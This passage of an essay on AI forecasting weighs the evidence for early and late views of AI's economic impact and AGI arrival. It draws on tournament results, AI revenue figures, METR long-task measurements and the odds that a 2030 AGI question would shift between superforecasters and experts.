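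In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. His example is driverless cars, which need approval city by city however well they drive. The tournament's climate questions also suggest that physical equipment can arrive much later than specialists hope, though these questions are few and concern other technologies.

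AI revenue is the best evidence on the other side. Even the AI Digest's participants, who were unusually optimistic about AI, predicted only about half the revenue that three companies had reached by the end of 2025. People evidently found the systems worth paying for sooner than either camp expected. But $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of world output, and a product can grow very fast from that level without transforming the economy.

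AI has had no large effects on output or employment so far. This is only weak evidence for forecasts of slow change, because Todd also expected no such effects by now, while arguing that AGI might arrive by 2030.

### Which results would help?

An outcome is a useful test of the early and late views only if they give it very different probabilities. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that participants in METR's pilot survey agreed they would learn little about whether AI will speed up its own development from seeing it outperform people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, and that many already expected AI to outperform people on those tasks by 2027. AI did so in 2025 on the five of the seven tasks that had a score.

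Success on month-long, open-ended research projects would be more informative. If AI outperformed human researchers on these, the median expert would put the chance of a threefold acceleration in effective computation at 20.5%, and the median superforecaster would put it at 18%. Both estimates would be higher than before and closer together.

AI performance on such long tasks is hard to measure. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at programming tasks that take a person 24 hours. A model released within weeks managed about 12 hours, but the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and the model could already do most of them. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours and doubted that METR could build enough new tasks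 to check it.

The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030, including the first to its question about Bostrom and AGI. The superforecasters gave "yes" a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Four more years without AGI would therefore do little to show which group is right about 2050.
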